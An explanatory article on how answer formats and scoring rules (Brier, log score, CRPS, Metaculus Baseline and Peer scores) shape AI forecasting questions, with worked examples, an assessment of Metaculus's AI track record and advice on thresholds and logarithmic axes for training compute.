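# Choosing binary, date, numeric and multiple-choice formats for AI forecasting questions

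## What a forecaster submits in each format and how it is scored

Forecasting questions are a way for people to state beliefs about the future precisely enough to be checked later. Each question specifies a future fact and a rule for settling it, and forecasters answer with probabilities. Once the answer is clear, the question *resolves* and a formula turns each forecast into a score. Websites and research groups now put such questions about AI to the public, professional forecasters and AI researchers. Typical subjects are the computation used to train the next large model, or the year in which AI will match people at most intellectual work.

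A question writer chooses among four common answer formats. A *binary question* resolves Yes or No, and the forecaster gives one probability. For a *numeric question*, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over amounts, and for a *date question*, a distribution over dates. Both are *continuous questions*. A *multiple-choice question* lists options, exactly one of which will be correct, and the forecaster divides 100% among them. Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, uses all four formats.

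### One belief in four formats

Take an invented AI company and its revenue in 2027. A forecaster, Dana, thinks 40 billion dollars is the likeliest figure, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 10 billion. That puts about 68% of her probability between 30 and 50 billion. (A realistic revenue forecast would probably have a longer upward tail, but the bell curve keeps the arithmetic short.)

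| Format | Question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Will 2027 revenue exceed 50 billion dollars? | 16% |
| Date | When will revenue over the previous twelve months first exceed 50 billion? | 16% by the end of 2027, 50% by mid-2028, 90% by the end of 2030 |
| Numeric | What will 2027 revenue be? | The whole bell curve |
| Multiple-choice | Which bin will 2027 revenue fall in? | Under 20 billion: 2%; 20 to 30: 14%; 30 to 40: 34%; 40 to 50: 34%; over 50: 16% |

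A binary answer takes the least work and gives the least information about what the forecaster believes. Someone whose best guess is 49 billion, with a standard deviation of only 1 billion, gives the same 16% as Dana, even though Dana finds 35 billion quite plausible and the other forecaster thinks it almost impossible. Metaculus accepts binary forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

For a numeric question on Metaculus, forecasters drag a slider to shape a bell curve, and they can add more curves with different weights if they see two or three separate scenarios. A continuous forecast on the site consists of 201 points on a cumulative curve, so it loses very little of the forecaster's belief.

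Bins (intervals cut from the number line, each with its own probability) keep the rough shape of the curve but lose detail. Here, 41 billion and 49 billion fall in the same bin, and so does everything above 50 billion in another, so a forecaster who thinks 90 billion is a serious possibility cannot show it. When Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions, it required the probabilities to sum to 100%, which prevents forecasters from submitting one common kind of incoherent forecast.

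The date question overlaps least with the other three. If revenue is growing, Dana's belief about 2027 determines only one point of her date answer, the 16% by 31 December 2027. The later points depend on what she expects from 2028 onward, which the other questions don't cover. Her date answer also doesn't show how likely she thinks a bad 2027 is, because revenue of 20 billion and revenue of 45 billion would both fall short of the threshold.

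### Reading a distribution

*Density* is probability per unit of the range at a given value. Dana's density at $40 billion is about 0.04 per billion dollars, so a $1 billion interval around that value holds about 4% of her probability. Her density at $55 billion is 0.013 per billion dollars. A density is not a probability, and it can exceed 1 if the unit is large enough.

The *cumulative distribution* gives, for each value, the probability that the outcome is at or below it. Dana's is 2% at 20 billion, 16% at 30 billion, 50% at 40 billion and 84% at 50 billion. Her binary answer, the probability that the outcome exceeds 50 billion, is 100% minus 84%, or 16%. A continuous forecast therefore contains an answer to every binary question of the form "will it exceed this amount?".

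Density and cumulative probability can give very different impressions of a disagreement. In an example from the Metaculus help pages, one user's density at 136 was 1.40 and the community's was 2.97, about twice as high. But the user put a 7% probability on an outcome below 136, while the community put 83% on it.

A *quantile* is the value at or below which a given share of the probability lies. Dana's 50% quantile, or median, is 40 billion, and her 90% quantile is about 53 billion.

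A continuous question also has a *range*, the interval over which forecasters shape their curves. Each bound is either closed or open, and forecasters can put probability beyond an open bound. Suppose the revenue question runs from 0 to 60 billion. The lower bound can be closed because revenue cannot be negative. The upper bound should be open because Dana gives about 2% to revenue above 60 billion, which is her *out-of-range probability*. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend an open bound wherever there is even a small chance of an outcome past it, and a range no wider than necessary.

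Outcomes sometimes fall outside a question's range. A Metaculus question on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the end of its range. Such an outcome is *censored*, meaning the resolution shows only that it lies past a limit. Metaculus then scores a forecast by the total probability it placed beyond that limit, because the forecast doesn't specify a density there. Ranges can also use a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

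### Why the scoring rule has to be proper

Scores create incentives, and these caused problems early in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described forecasters who either ignored the verification system or stated whatever would score well. He wanted a scoring rule that gave them no reason to do so.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the modern definition of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives her a worse expected score.

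The most obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened, fails this test. Under this rule, 80% on Yes earns 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show what goes wrong, and Dana's case is much the same because her 16% is close to one in six. The table gives her expected scores, by her own belief, for four possible reports. The Brier and log scores are the two proper rules whose formulas follow.

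| Dana reports | Obvious rule (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.160 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.147 | −0.52 |
| 16% (her belief) | 0.73 | 0.134 | −0.44 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.154 | −0.49 |

Under the obvious rule, Dana does best by reporting 0%. Readers would then conclude that she considers revenue above 50 billion impossible, when she gives it a 16% chance. Under both proper rules, she does best by reporting 16%.

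Continuous questions have the same defect when a forecaster's score is the probability density she gave to the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery show that this rule encourages forecasters to concentrate probability around the value they think most likely. Dana's expected score is 0.028 if she submits her honest curve. It rises to 0.040 if she claims to be certain that revenue will fall within 1 billion of 40 billion, even though she gives that interval only an 8% chance.

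### The Brier score, the log score and CRPS

Say revenue comes in at 45 billion dollars. The binary question resolves No.

The *Brier score* of a binary forecast is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Dana's score is 0.16² = 0.026. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the figure on a yes-or-no question. On the five bins, it gives Dana 0.60. A "Brier score of 0.2" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which version the writer used.

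The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, or, on a continuous question, of the density $f$ at the outcome $x$:

$$\text{log score} = \ln P(\text{outcome}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{log score} = \ln f(x)$$

Dana gave 84% to No, so her binary log score is ln 0.84 = −0.17. She gave 34% to the bin from 40 to 50 billion, for a score of −1.08. Her density at 45 billion is 0.035 per billion dollars, for a score of −3.35. These three scores are not comparable, because the density score depends on the unit. If density were measured per million dollars, that score would be 6.9 lower. The shift is the same for every forecaster, so forecasters can still be compared on a single question.

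The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, uses the whole cumulative distribution $F$:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\right)^2 dy$$

At each threshold $y$, take the forecast probability that revenue is at or below $y$. Compare it with the truth, which is 0 for thresholds below the actual revenue and 1 from there up. Square the gap, then add up the squares along the number line. This is the same as computing a Brier score for every possible threshold question and summing them all. For a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula. With the sign set so that lower is better, it is

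$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Dana's $z$ is 0.5, so her CRPS is 10 × (0.191 + 0.704 − 0.564), or 3.3 billion dollars. The result comes in the unit of the outcome. Someone who had named 40 billion with complete certainty would get a CRPS of 5 billion, the plain size of the error, so Dana's admission of uncertainty paid off.

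### Near misses

The log score is *local*: it depends only on the probability or density at the value that occurred. CRPS is *sensitive to distance*, which means that probability placed close to the outcome counts for more than probability placed far away. The two rules can disagree about who did better. Here are Dana and two rivals on the numeric question, with revenue again at 45 billion:

| Forecast | Density at 45 billion | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS, billion dollars (lower is better) |
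|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: centre 40, standard deviation 10 | 0.035 | −3.35 | 3.3 |
| Flat from 0 to 60 | 0.017 | −4.09 | 8.8 |
| Centre 50, standard deviation 2 | 0.009 | −4.74 | 3.9 |

Dana's forecast scores best under both rules. But the log score ranks the flat forecast, which contains no information beyond the range itself, above the narrow forecast that missed by 5 billion, while CRPS gives the narrow forecast less than half the flat one's penalty. Which ranking is fairer depends on what the forecast was for. A budget planner would much prefer the narrow curve, but anyone who bet heavily against revenue below 46 billion because the narrow curve gave it a 2% chance would have done better with the flat one.

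The disagreement also appears with bins. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example of three forecasts of a wind farm's output over five ordered bins. Each forecast puts 60% on the middle bin, and the output falls in that bin. The last column shows the ranked probability score, which is the version of CRPS for ordered bins.

| Probabilities for the five bins | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score, 0-to-2 form (lower is better) | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
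|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 60%, 10%, 10% | −0.51 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0%, 20%, 60%, 20%, 0% | −0.51 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 20%, 0%, 60%, 0%, 20% | −0.51 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

All three forecasts get the same log score. The first gets the best Brier score, because the Brier score penalises probability concentrated on wrong bins, however close those bins are to the correct one. For the same reason, the second and third forecasts get equal Brier scores. Only the ranked probability score rewards the forecaster who put the remaining 40% next to the correct bin. Young, in *Scoring Rules*, therefore calls the Brier score inappropriate for ordered outcomes with three or more values.

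Statisticians have argued for decades over whether a scoring rule should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's view from 1979 that only the probability attached to a small interval around the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. They consider this debatable and point to atmospheric scientists, who wanted credit for near misses. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that the log score is essentially the only differentiable local rule.

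*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives another argument for the log score, which is that it respects conditional probability, so a forecast gets the same score whether it is scored whole or in parts. Dana's 34% for the bin from 40 to 50 billion equals a 50% chance of passing 40 times a 68% chance of staying below 50 after passing 40. The log scores for those two parts add up to −1.08, the same as the score for the single bin. With the 0-to-2 Brier score, the whole forecast scores 0.60 and the parts add up to 0.70.

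The log score and CRPS each have a weakness in the tails. A forecaster who gives zero probability to what happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later score can offset. CRPS, by contrast, can be quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022). It also grows in proportion to the quantity being forecast, so when raw CRPS is averaged over a company with revenue around 40 billion and a start-up with revenue around 40 million, the start-up has almost no effect on the result.

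*Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) reports that local and non-local rules generally gave comparable results, in its weather data and in other experience. The choice of rule probably affects rankings more for AI questions, because weather services score large numbers of similar forecasts, whereas a set of AI questions may have a few dozen, some with outcomes far from what anyone expected. More questions would not fully remove the differences. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many questions.

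### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score. Raw log scores on binary and multiple-choice questions are never above zero, which users found confusing, so the site rescales them in two ways.

The *Baseline score* compares a forecast with chance. Its general form, from Metaculus, is

$$\text{Baseline} = 100 \times \frac{\text{log score of the forecast} - \text{log score of the chance forecast}}{\text{scale}}$$

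On a binary question, the chance forecast is 50% and the scale is ln 2. On a multiple-choice question with $N$ options, the chance forecast is $1/N$ for each option and the scale is ln $N$. A perfect forecast therefore scores +100 in both formats, and a chance forecast scores 0. On a continuous question, the chance forecast is flat across the range, with 5% of the probability beyond each open bound. The scale is 2, which Metaculus chose empirically so that average scores would roughly match those on binary questions.

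Dana's scores from one unchanged belief, for revenue of 45 billion and for revenue of 55 billion, come out as follows:

| Format | Baseline score at 45 billion | Baseline score at 55 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, over 50 billion? | +75 | −164 |
| Multiple-choice, five bins | +33 | −14 |
| Numeric, range 0 to 60 billion, open above | +40 | −10 |

On the binary question, an extra 10 billion of revenue turns a good score into a terrible one, because the question's 50 billion threshold lies between the two outcomes. In the other two formats, it lowers the score only slightly. Metaculus also limits how extreme a forecast can be, so the worst possible Baseline score is −897 on a binary question and −230 on a continuous one.

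The numeric score also depends on the question's range, which Dana doesn't choose. If the range were 0 to 120 billion, her same curve would score +75 if the outcome were 45 billion, because a flat forecast over a wider range is easier to beat. Each doubling of the range adds about 35 points.

The *Peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

$$\text{Peer} = 100 \times \text{average of (own log score} - \text{each other forecaster's log score)}$$

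Suppose Dana gave No 84% and two others gave it 70% and 95%. If the question resolves No, Dana's Peer score is +3 and the others' are −24 and +21, respectively. Peer scores always sum to zero. The width of the range has almost no effect on them, because it shifts everyone's log score by the same amount. A positive Peer score may mean only that the other forecasters did badly.

Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open. This could reward dishonest forecasts on questions of the form "will it happen before this date?", which can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. If scoring stopped at resolution, a forecaster could start near 99%, get full marks if Yes came quickly, and lower her forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus assigns a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. In its worked example, where someone may lose a job this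 week or at the end of the year, this strategy would score +68 without the rule, compared with +36 for honest forecasting. The rule changes the scores to +48 for the strategy and +56 for honest forecasting.

### Where the format makes a difference

A question's format can change three things, any of which may cause a poor result on an AI question. The first is what people report. Dana says 16% when asked directly about 50 billion, but when dragging a slider she may settle on a curve that puts only 8% above that amount, without looking at the percentage.

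Formats also differ in how the report is scored. The same belief and the same revenue score −164 in one case and −10 in the other only because the question's format and scoring rule differ.

Third, the formats differ in how individual forecasts combine into a group forecast. Suppose three people divide their probability over three options as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for every option is 30%, so the group forecast adds up to 90%. Metaculus allows this when the options are separate binary questions on one page, but a multiple-choice forecast must be adjusted to total 100%. Whole distributions can be pooled in several ways, which can give quite different curves.

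## Comparing yes-or-no questions and ranges in Metaculus's AI record

In May 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its AI forecasts, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, in response to a claim that its forecasts on binary AI questions were close to chance. Metaculus disputed the claim and added that forecasters had done better on continuous questions than on binary ones. The published figures are too weak to show this, mostly because the two formats produce different scores even when the forecaster's knowledge is the same. If forecasters did do better on continuous questions, question writers would have a good reason to ask for numbers and dates instead of yes-or-no probabilities.

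### The 2023 results

Metaculus took the resolved questions from four AI categories. There were 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. The subjects included AI capabilities, funding for AI labs, export bans and the popularity of research fields.

The analysis covers two group forecasts. The *Community Prediction* is a median of users' forecasts, weighted by time. The *Metaculus Prediction* gives more weight to users with good records and then extremises the result, which pushes a binary forecast away from 50%. Each score is an average over the time a question was open.

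| Forecast | Brier score, binary questions (lower is better) | CRPS, continuous questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline: always 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert a Brier score by subtracting its square root from 1. By this conversion, 0.207 is the score of someone who always gives 54.5% to the correct answer. Hard questions limit how well anyone can score. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ expects a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is worse than 0.207 whenever $p$ is between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus ran a simulation in which each of the 64 questions resolved Yes with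 exactly the community's average probability. The score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real result is compatible with a well-calibrated crowd.

A constant 50% is a weak baseline, though. *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus's analysis of a 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, reports that about 70% of the binary questions on the site's main feed resolve No. On questions with that mix, answering 30% every time scores 0.21 without any knowledge of the individual questions. If the 64 AI questions had a similar mix, the Community Prediction barely beat this rule, while the Metaculus Prediction beat it comfortably.

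### One belief can produce both scores

Metaculus described the table's Brier scores and CRPS figures as roughly comparable. It had rescaled every question's range to run from 0 to 1, which makes CRPS an average of Brier scores over all thresholds rather than a sum.

The trouble is that many thresholds in a range are easy. Dana, the forecaster from the previous section, expects her AI company to earn 40 billion dollars in 2027, with a standard deviation of 10 billion. She is nearly certain that revenue will exceed 15 billion, and thresholds like that lower her average score. Someone writing a binary question picks a single threshold, usually one where the answer is in doubt.

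The next table shows Dana's expected scores if she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that revenue follows her bell curve. The know-nothing forecast is 50% on the binary questions and flat across the range on the numeric ones.

| Question | Dana's expected score | Know-nothing forecast | Dana's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will revenue exceed 20 billion? | 0.022 | 0.25 | 91% |
| Will revenue exceed 40 billion? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
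| Will revenue exceed 45.5 billion? | 0.206 | 0.25 | 17% |
| What will revenue be? (range 0 to 60 billion) | 0.093 | 0.137 | 33% |
| What will revenue be? (range 0 to 120 billion) | 0.047 | 0.118 | 60% |

Dana expects a score of 0.206 on the question with the 45.5 billion threshold and 0.093 on the narrower numeric question. These are almost exactly the Community Prediction's two scores in 2023, but both of Dana's come from the same belief about the same quantity. A gap of that size is therefore very weak evidence about whether people forecast better in one format.

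The Community Prediction improved on the baseline by 17% on binary questions and 44% on continuous ones, but this gap is limited evidence of better forecasting on continuous questions, because the improvement also depends on how a question is set up. Dana's improvement ranges from 0% to 91% depending on the threshold, and from 33% to 60% depending on how wide a range the question writer chose.

Metaculus had strong evidence for a narrower claim, that the community's forecasts on continuous questions were better than a flat distribution over each question's range. When it resampled the 88 continuous questions to see how far luck could move the score, the community did as badly as the flat baseline in less than 0.1% of the resamples.

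### Which questions went into each average

The binary and continuous questions also covered different topics, and the choice of questions can change an average score a lot. The critic's figure of 0.237 for the community came from a subset of the binary AI questions, while the score on all 64 was 0.207. That difference is more than two-thirds as large as the community's lead over a constant 50% forecast on the full set.

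Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most others, but it had no measure of whether the binary AI questions were harder than the continuous ones. The 2023 comparison did not adjust for question difficulty, whereas ForecastBench, an AI forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts its Brier scores for it. A cleaner test would ask two similar groups about the same quantity. One group would forecast a full probability distribution, and the other would answer a yes-or-no question about one threshold. The researcher would calculate the first group's probability for that threshold from its distribution, so that both groups could receive Brier scores on the same question.

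In a comment under the analysis, a reader compared the two group forecasts on continuous questions. The Community Prediction had the better CRPS, 0.096 against 0.103, but seemed to have the worse log score, 0.969 against 0.842. One of the analysis's authors replied that higher log scores are better on Metaculus's track-record page. The Community Prediction was therefore ahead on both measures, and the reader corrected the comment.

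The log scores were further apart than the CRPS figures, which the author attributed to overconfidence on the worst continuous AI questions. The crowd was already overconfident on these, and extremising its forecasts made them more so. The log score penalises this more heavily than the rescaled CRPS, which cannot go above 1. The author thought that local rules such as the log score are more appealing in theory but probably add noise in practice.

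This exchange doesn't tell us whether people forecast better in one format. It does point to a practical difference, because the Metaculus Prediction beat the simpler median on binary questions and lost to it on continuous ones. An adjustment that improves a crowd's probabilities may damage its distributions. (The Metaculus Prediction also weights users by past performance, so extremising may not account for the whole difference.)

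### Later results by question type

More recent comparisons come mostly from tests of AI forecasters, on questions about many subjects besides AI. The largest is from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. In its 2026 benchmark, BTF-3, AI agents use a frozen copy of the web to forecast events whose outcomes are now known. FutureSearch scored the 2,015 binary questions with Brier scores and the 371 numeric questions with a ranked probability score normalised to the same scale.

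Seven of the nine agents did slightly worse on the numeric questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116 on binary questions and 0.128 on numeric ones. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two exceptions, with 0.137 on binary questions and 0.130 on numeric ones. The 2023 pattern, in which the continuous score was less than half the binary one, did not appear. The forecasters and subjects were different, so this doesn't refute Metaculus's claim about its own users, but it suggests that continuous questions have no general advantage. FutureSearch counts each numeric question three times in its overall score because it considers a numeric forecast more informative.

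Metaculus's own tournament series, FutureEval, compares AI bots with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus compared the teams with a *head-to-head score*, a Peer score between just two participants, taken when each question closed. A positive score means the bots did better.

| Question type | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
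|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.51 (63 questions) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 (21 questions) |

A score of −2.51 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 2.5% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. Like other Peer scores, this measure barely depends on the width of a numeric range, so it avoids the main problem with the 2023 comparison. But it shows only which team did better in each format, so both teams could find numeric questions very hard and still score close to zero.

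In 2025 the bots lagged further behind on numeric questions than on binary ones, and in 2026 they were ahead on numeric questions and behind on binary ones. Metaculus warned readers not to give these splits much credence because the samples were small. Some features of the numeric questions also favour bots. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst answers, although the website also stops people from making forecasts that bad. When the outcome has to be a whole number, some bot makers put spikes of probability on whole numbers. This raises the density at the outcome without any better forecasting, and people entering forecasts on a screen can't easily copy it. Metaculus converts such questions to a separate discrete type when it finds them.

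Metaculus also combined team members' forecasts differently by format, taking the median on binary questions and averaging the whole distributions on numeric ones, so part of any difference between formats may come from the pooling. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an overall score of −0.26 for the next tournament, again too close to zero to separate the teams.

A third source, *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), also includes date questions. Its benchmark has 1,758 yes-or-no, 139 date and 349 numeric questions from Metaculus. The paper tested small and mostly old language models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which gave a single answer and a confidence level for each question. The models looked worst on dates, where nearly all had a CRPS close to 1.0, compared with 0.57 to 0.86 on numeric questions and Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.82 on yes-or-no questions.

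These figures can't be used to rank the formats either, because they measure how closely a model's confidence matched a figure derived from the Metaculus crowd's forecast, and the date results cover between 4 and 26 questions per model. The numeric results also vary greatly with the choice of error measure. For the same answers to 81 questions, GPT-2 XL had an error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Yuan and colleagues used percentage errors, and 0.75 when they used absolute errors.

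### How much one threshold can tell you

A better argument for continuous questions is that a yes-or-no question about a quantity records only one point of the forecaster's cumulative distribution, such as the 16% probability Dana gave to revenue above 50 billion.

How useful that one point is depends on where the question writer puts the threshold. Information theory measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question in *bits*:

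$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A yes-or-no question at 50% carries 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. At 90% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, so it would take about twelve separate 99% questions to resolve as much uncertainty as one 50% question.

This matters a lot for AI, where a quantity can grow past a threshold while the question is still open. Suppose someone asks whether a company's revenue will exceed 20 billion when that seems about 50% likely, and a few months later the company is already earning at twice that rate. Everyone moves to 97% or 99%. If the question resolves Yes, those two forecasts get Brier scores of 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the question barely separates good forecasters from bad ones. It also improves the site's average Brier score, so a track record with many such questions would look excellent. On a numeric question with a range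 that extended far enough, forecasters could move their curves upward and still disagree about the amount.

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide from the Parallel Forecast project, calls this kind of mistake "failed parameter tuning", meaning that the writer has set an adjustable value in the question at a point that doesn't maximise uncertainty. The guide's example is whether global investment in AI research and development would be below $100 trillion in 2020. That is more than the world economy produced that year, so the answer was never in doubt. Thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting.

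The guide also gives a subtler example, a question about when AI will be able to do 100% of jobs at close to the level of a median employee. The answer could be very different for 99.999% of jobs, because a few odd occupations ("underwater basket weaving") might resist automation for uninteresting reasons. The date is highly uncertain, but the uncertainty is about these occupations rather than AI's broader ability to do jobs.

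However, the most uncertain question isn't always the best one to ask. A regulator may care more about whether a disaster has a 1% or a 3% chance than about an evenly balanced question with nothing at stake. The number of bits also depends on the forecast, which may be wrong. Metaculus reports that on one question about how AI bots would rank in a Metaculus forecasting contest, the professionals put the chance of Yes at 0.7% and the bots put it at 81%. By the professionals' forecast, the question had only 0.06 bits of uncertainty, but it resolved Yes, which was a surprise of about 7 bits by the same forecast.

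### When to ask a yes-or-no question

Some events, such as a legislature passing a law, have no underlying number, so a numeric version of the question would make no sense. One example is the FutureEval question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, which resolved Yes. Other yes-or-no questions set a cutoff on a quantity or date that could be forecast directly. The tournament also included a question on whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. A probability for that question is one point on a cumulative distribution over filing dates.

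Binary questions still need careful wording. The Parallel Forecast guide gives the example of a question on whether any government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the United States nationalised Ford to make cars, the question might resolve Yes because Ford has a research division for self-driving cars.

Binary questions also take less work to answer, which may attract more forecasters. In the 2023 data, nearly twice as many users answered binary questions as continuous ones. This is only weak evidence that the continuous format put people off, because both types received about 160 forecasts per question. The smaller group answering continuous questions forecast more often, about 12 times per person compared with 5.

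Another advantage of binary questions for prediction markets is that a contract can pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 16 cents implies a probability of roughly 16%. Scoring is also simpler, and anyone can check a Brier score by hand.

A question writer who wants these advantages and more of the curve can ask about several thresholds, such as $30, $40, $50 and $60 billion. Each answer adds a point to the cumulative distribution, and at least one threshold will probably stay uncertain as revenue grows. However, forecasters have more work to do and may contradict themselves, for example by giving a 20% chance to revenue above $50 billion and a 25% chance to revenue above $60 billion.

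## Asking about training compute on a logarithmic scale

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have grown so fast that a question about runs a few years ahead must allow for answers that differ by factors of ten or a hundred. A logarithmic axis, which spaces values by ratio, suits that range much better than an ordinary number line. It also changes the curves people draw and how some scoring rules treat them.

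Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is a group of numeric questions, one for each of several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For one of the dates, the community forecast had a 25% quantile of 7,718, a median of 16,980 and a 75% quantile of 37,330. The range had an open upper bound at 1 million petaFLOPS-days, and the community put 0.8% of its probability above that. The result was 13,500, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the community earned a Baseline score of +26.7.

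The median is 2.2 times the lower quantile, and the upper quantile is 2.2 times the median, as in a curve that is symmetric on a log axis. A Metaculus forecast has 201 points, which divide the range into 200 cells. On a linear axis from near zero to 1 million, the middle half of this forecast would have fitted into about six of those cells.

Metaculus lists resolutions of 31,700 and 321,000 for other dates in the group. One copy of the page shows 321,000 beside the forecast above, but that forecast put far too little probability on a result that high to earn a positive Baseline score. For the last date, the middle half of the forecast ran from 7 million to 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, or roughly 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP.

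Some forecasts span an even wider range. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many* asks about the largest training run before gross world product grows by more than 30% in a year. Its eight forecasters had a central estimate of 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP and an interval from 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹. A linear axis would be useless here because the top of the interval is 27 billion times the bottom.

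### How each axis divides the range

Take an invented question about the largest training run by some date, with a range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP and 200 cells.

| Part of the range | Cells, linear axis | Flat forecast, linear axis | Cells, log axis | Flat forecast, log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 1.8 | 0.9% | 67 | 33% |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 18 | 9% | 67 | 33% |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 180 | 90% | 67 | 33% |

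On the linear axis, each cell is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP wide. The first runs from 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵, so a forecaster can't show whether she expects 2 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁵. On the log axis, each cell covers a 3.5% increase.

A flat forecast also expresses very different beliefs on the linear and logarithmic scales. Someone who leaves the linear curve flat assigns a 90% probability to a run above 10²⁷ FLOP, probably without meaning to.

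Log axes can mislead forecasters too. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 Metaculus users made in 2022. Some questions used a log axis and others a linear one. Forecast curves that probably looked reasonable on the log axis had very long upper tails once the researchers converted them to ordinary case counts.

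The compute forecast above has the same property. A bell curve on a log axis with those quantiles has a median of about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days but a mean of about 34,000. Its density in ordinary units peaks near 4,300, below the 25% quantile. A forecaster who drags the centre of the curve to her "most likely value" may not realise that the centre is only the median.

The mpox forecasts on log axes still tended to score better, especially two and three weeks ahead. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that the unintended tails helped, because most people had underestimated the outbreak and the tails reached the true numbers. The comparison used only five numeric questions, so it is weak evidence that log axes improve forecasts. The researchers recommend that platforms check whether a curve drawn on a log axis matches what the forecaster intended.

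### The platform's formula, and what to do about zero

Three settings fix the axis on Metaculus: `range_min`, `range_max` and `zero_point`. If `zero_point` is empty, the axis is linear. Otherwise, Metaculus converts a value $x$ into a position $u$ between 0 and 1. With $a$ for `range_min`, $b$ for `range_max` and $z$ for `zero_point`, its code computes

$$u = \frac{\ln\left[(x-a)(r-1) + (b-a)\right] - \ln(b-a)}{\ln r}, \qquad r = \frac{b-z}{a-z}$$

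Since $r - 1 = (b-a)/(a-z)$, this simplifies to

$$u = \frac{\ln\dfrac{x-z}{a-z}}{\ln\dfrac{b-z}{a-z}}$$

`zero_point` is the value the platform subtracts before taking logarithms. When it is 0, the axis is an ordinary log axis, and 10²⁶ is a third of the way along it in the invented question.

An ordinary log axis cannot include zero. This is a problem for a question about the largest training run in a particular country, where the answer could be zero, but not for one about the largest run in the world. One solution is to set a small positive `range_min` and leave the lower bound open. In an example from Metaculus, a question about COVID-19 deaths ran from 200 to 100 million, with `zero_point` at 0 and both bounds open. Zero deaths and 150 deaths would both have counted as "below the range".

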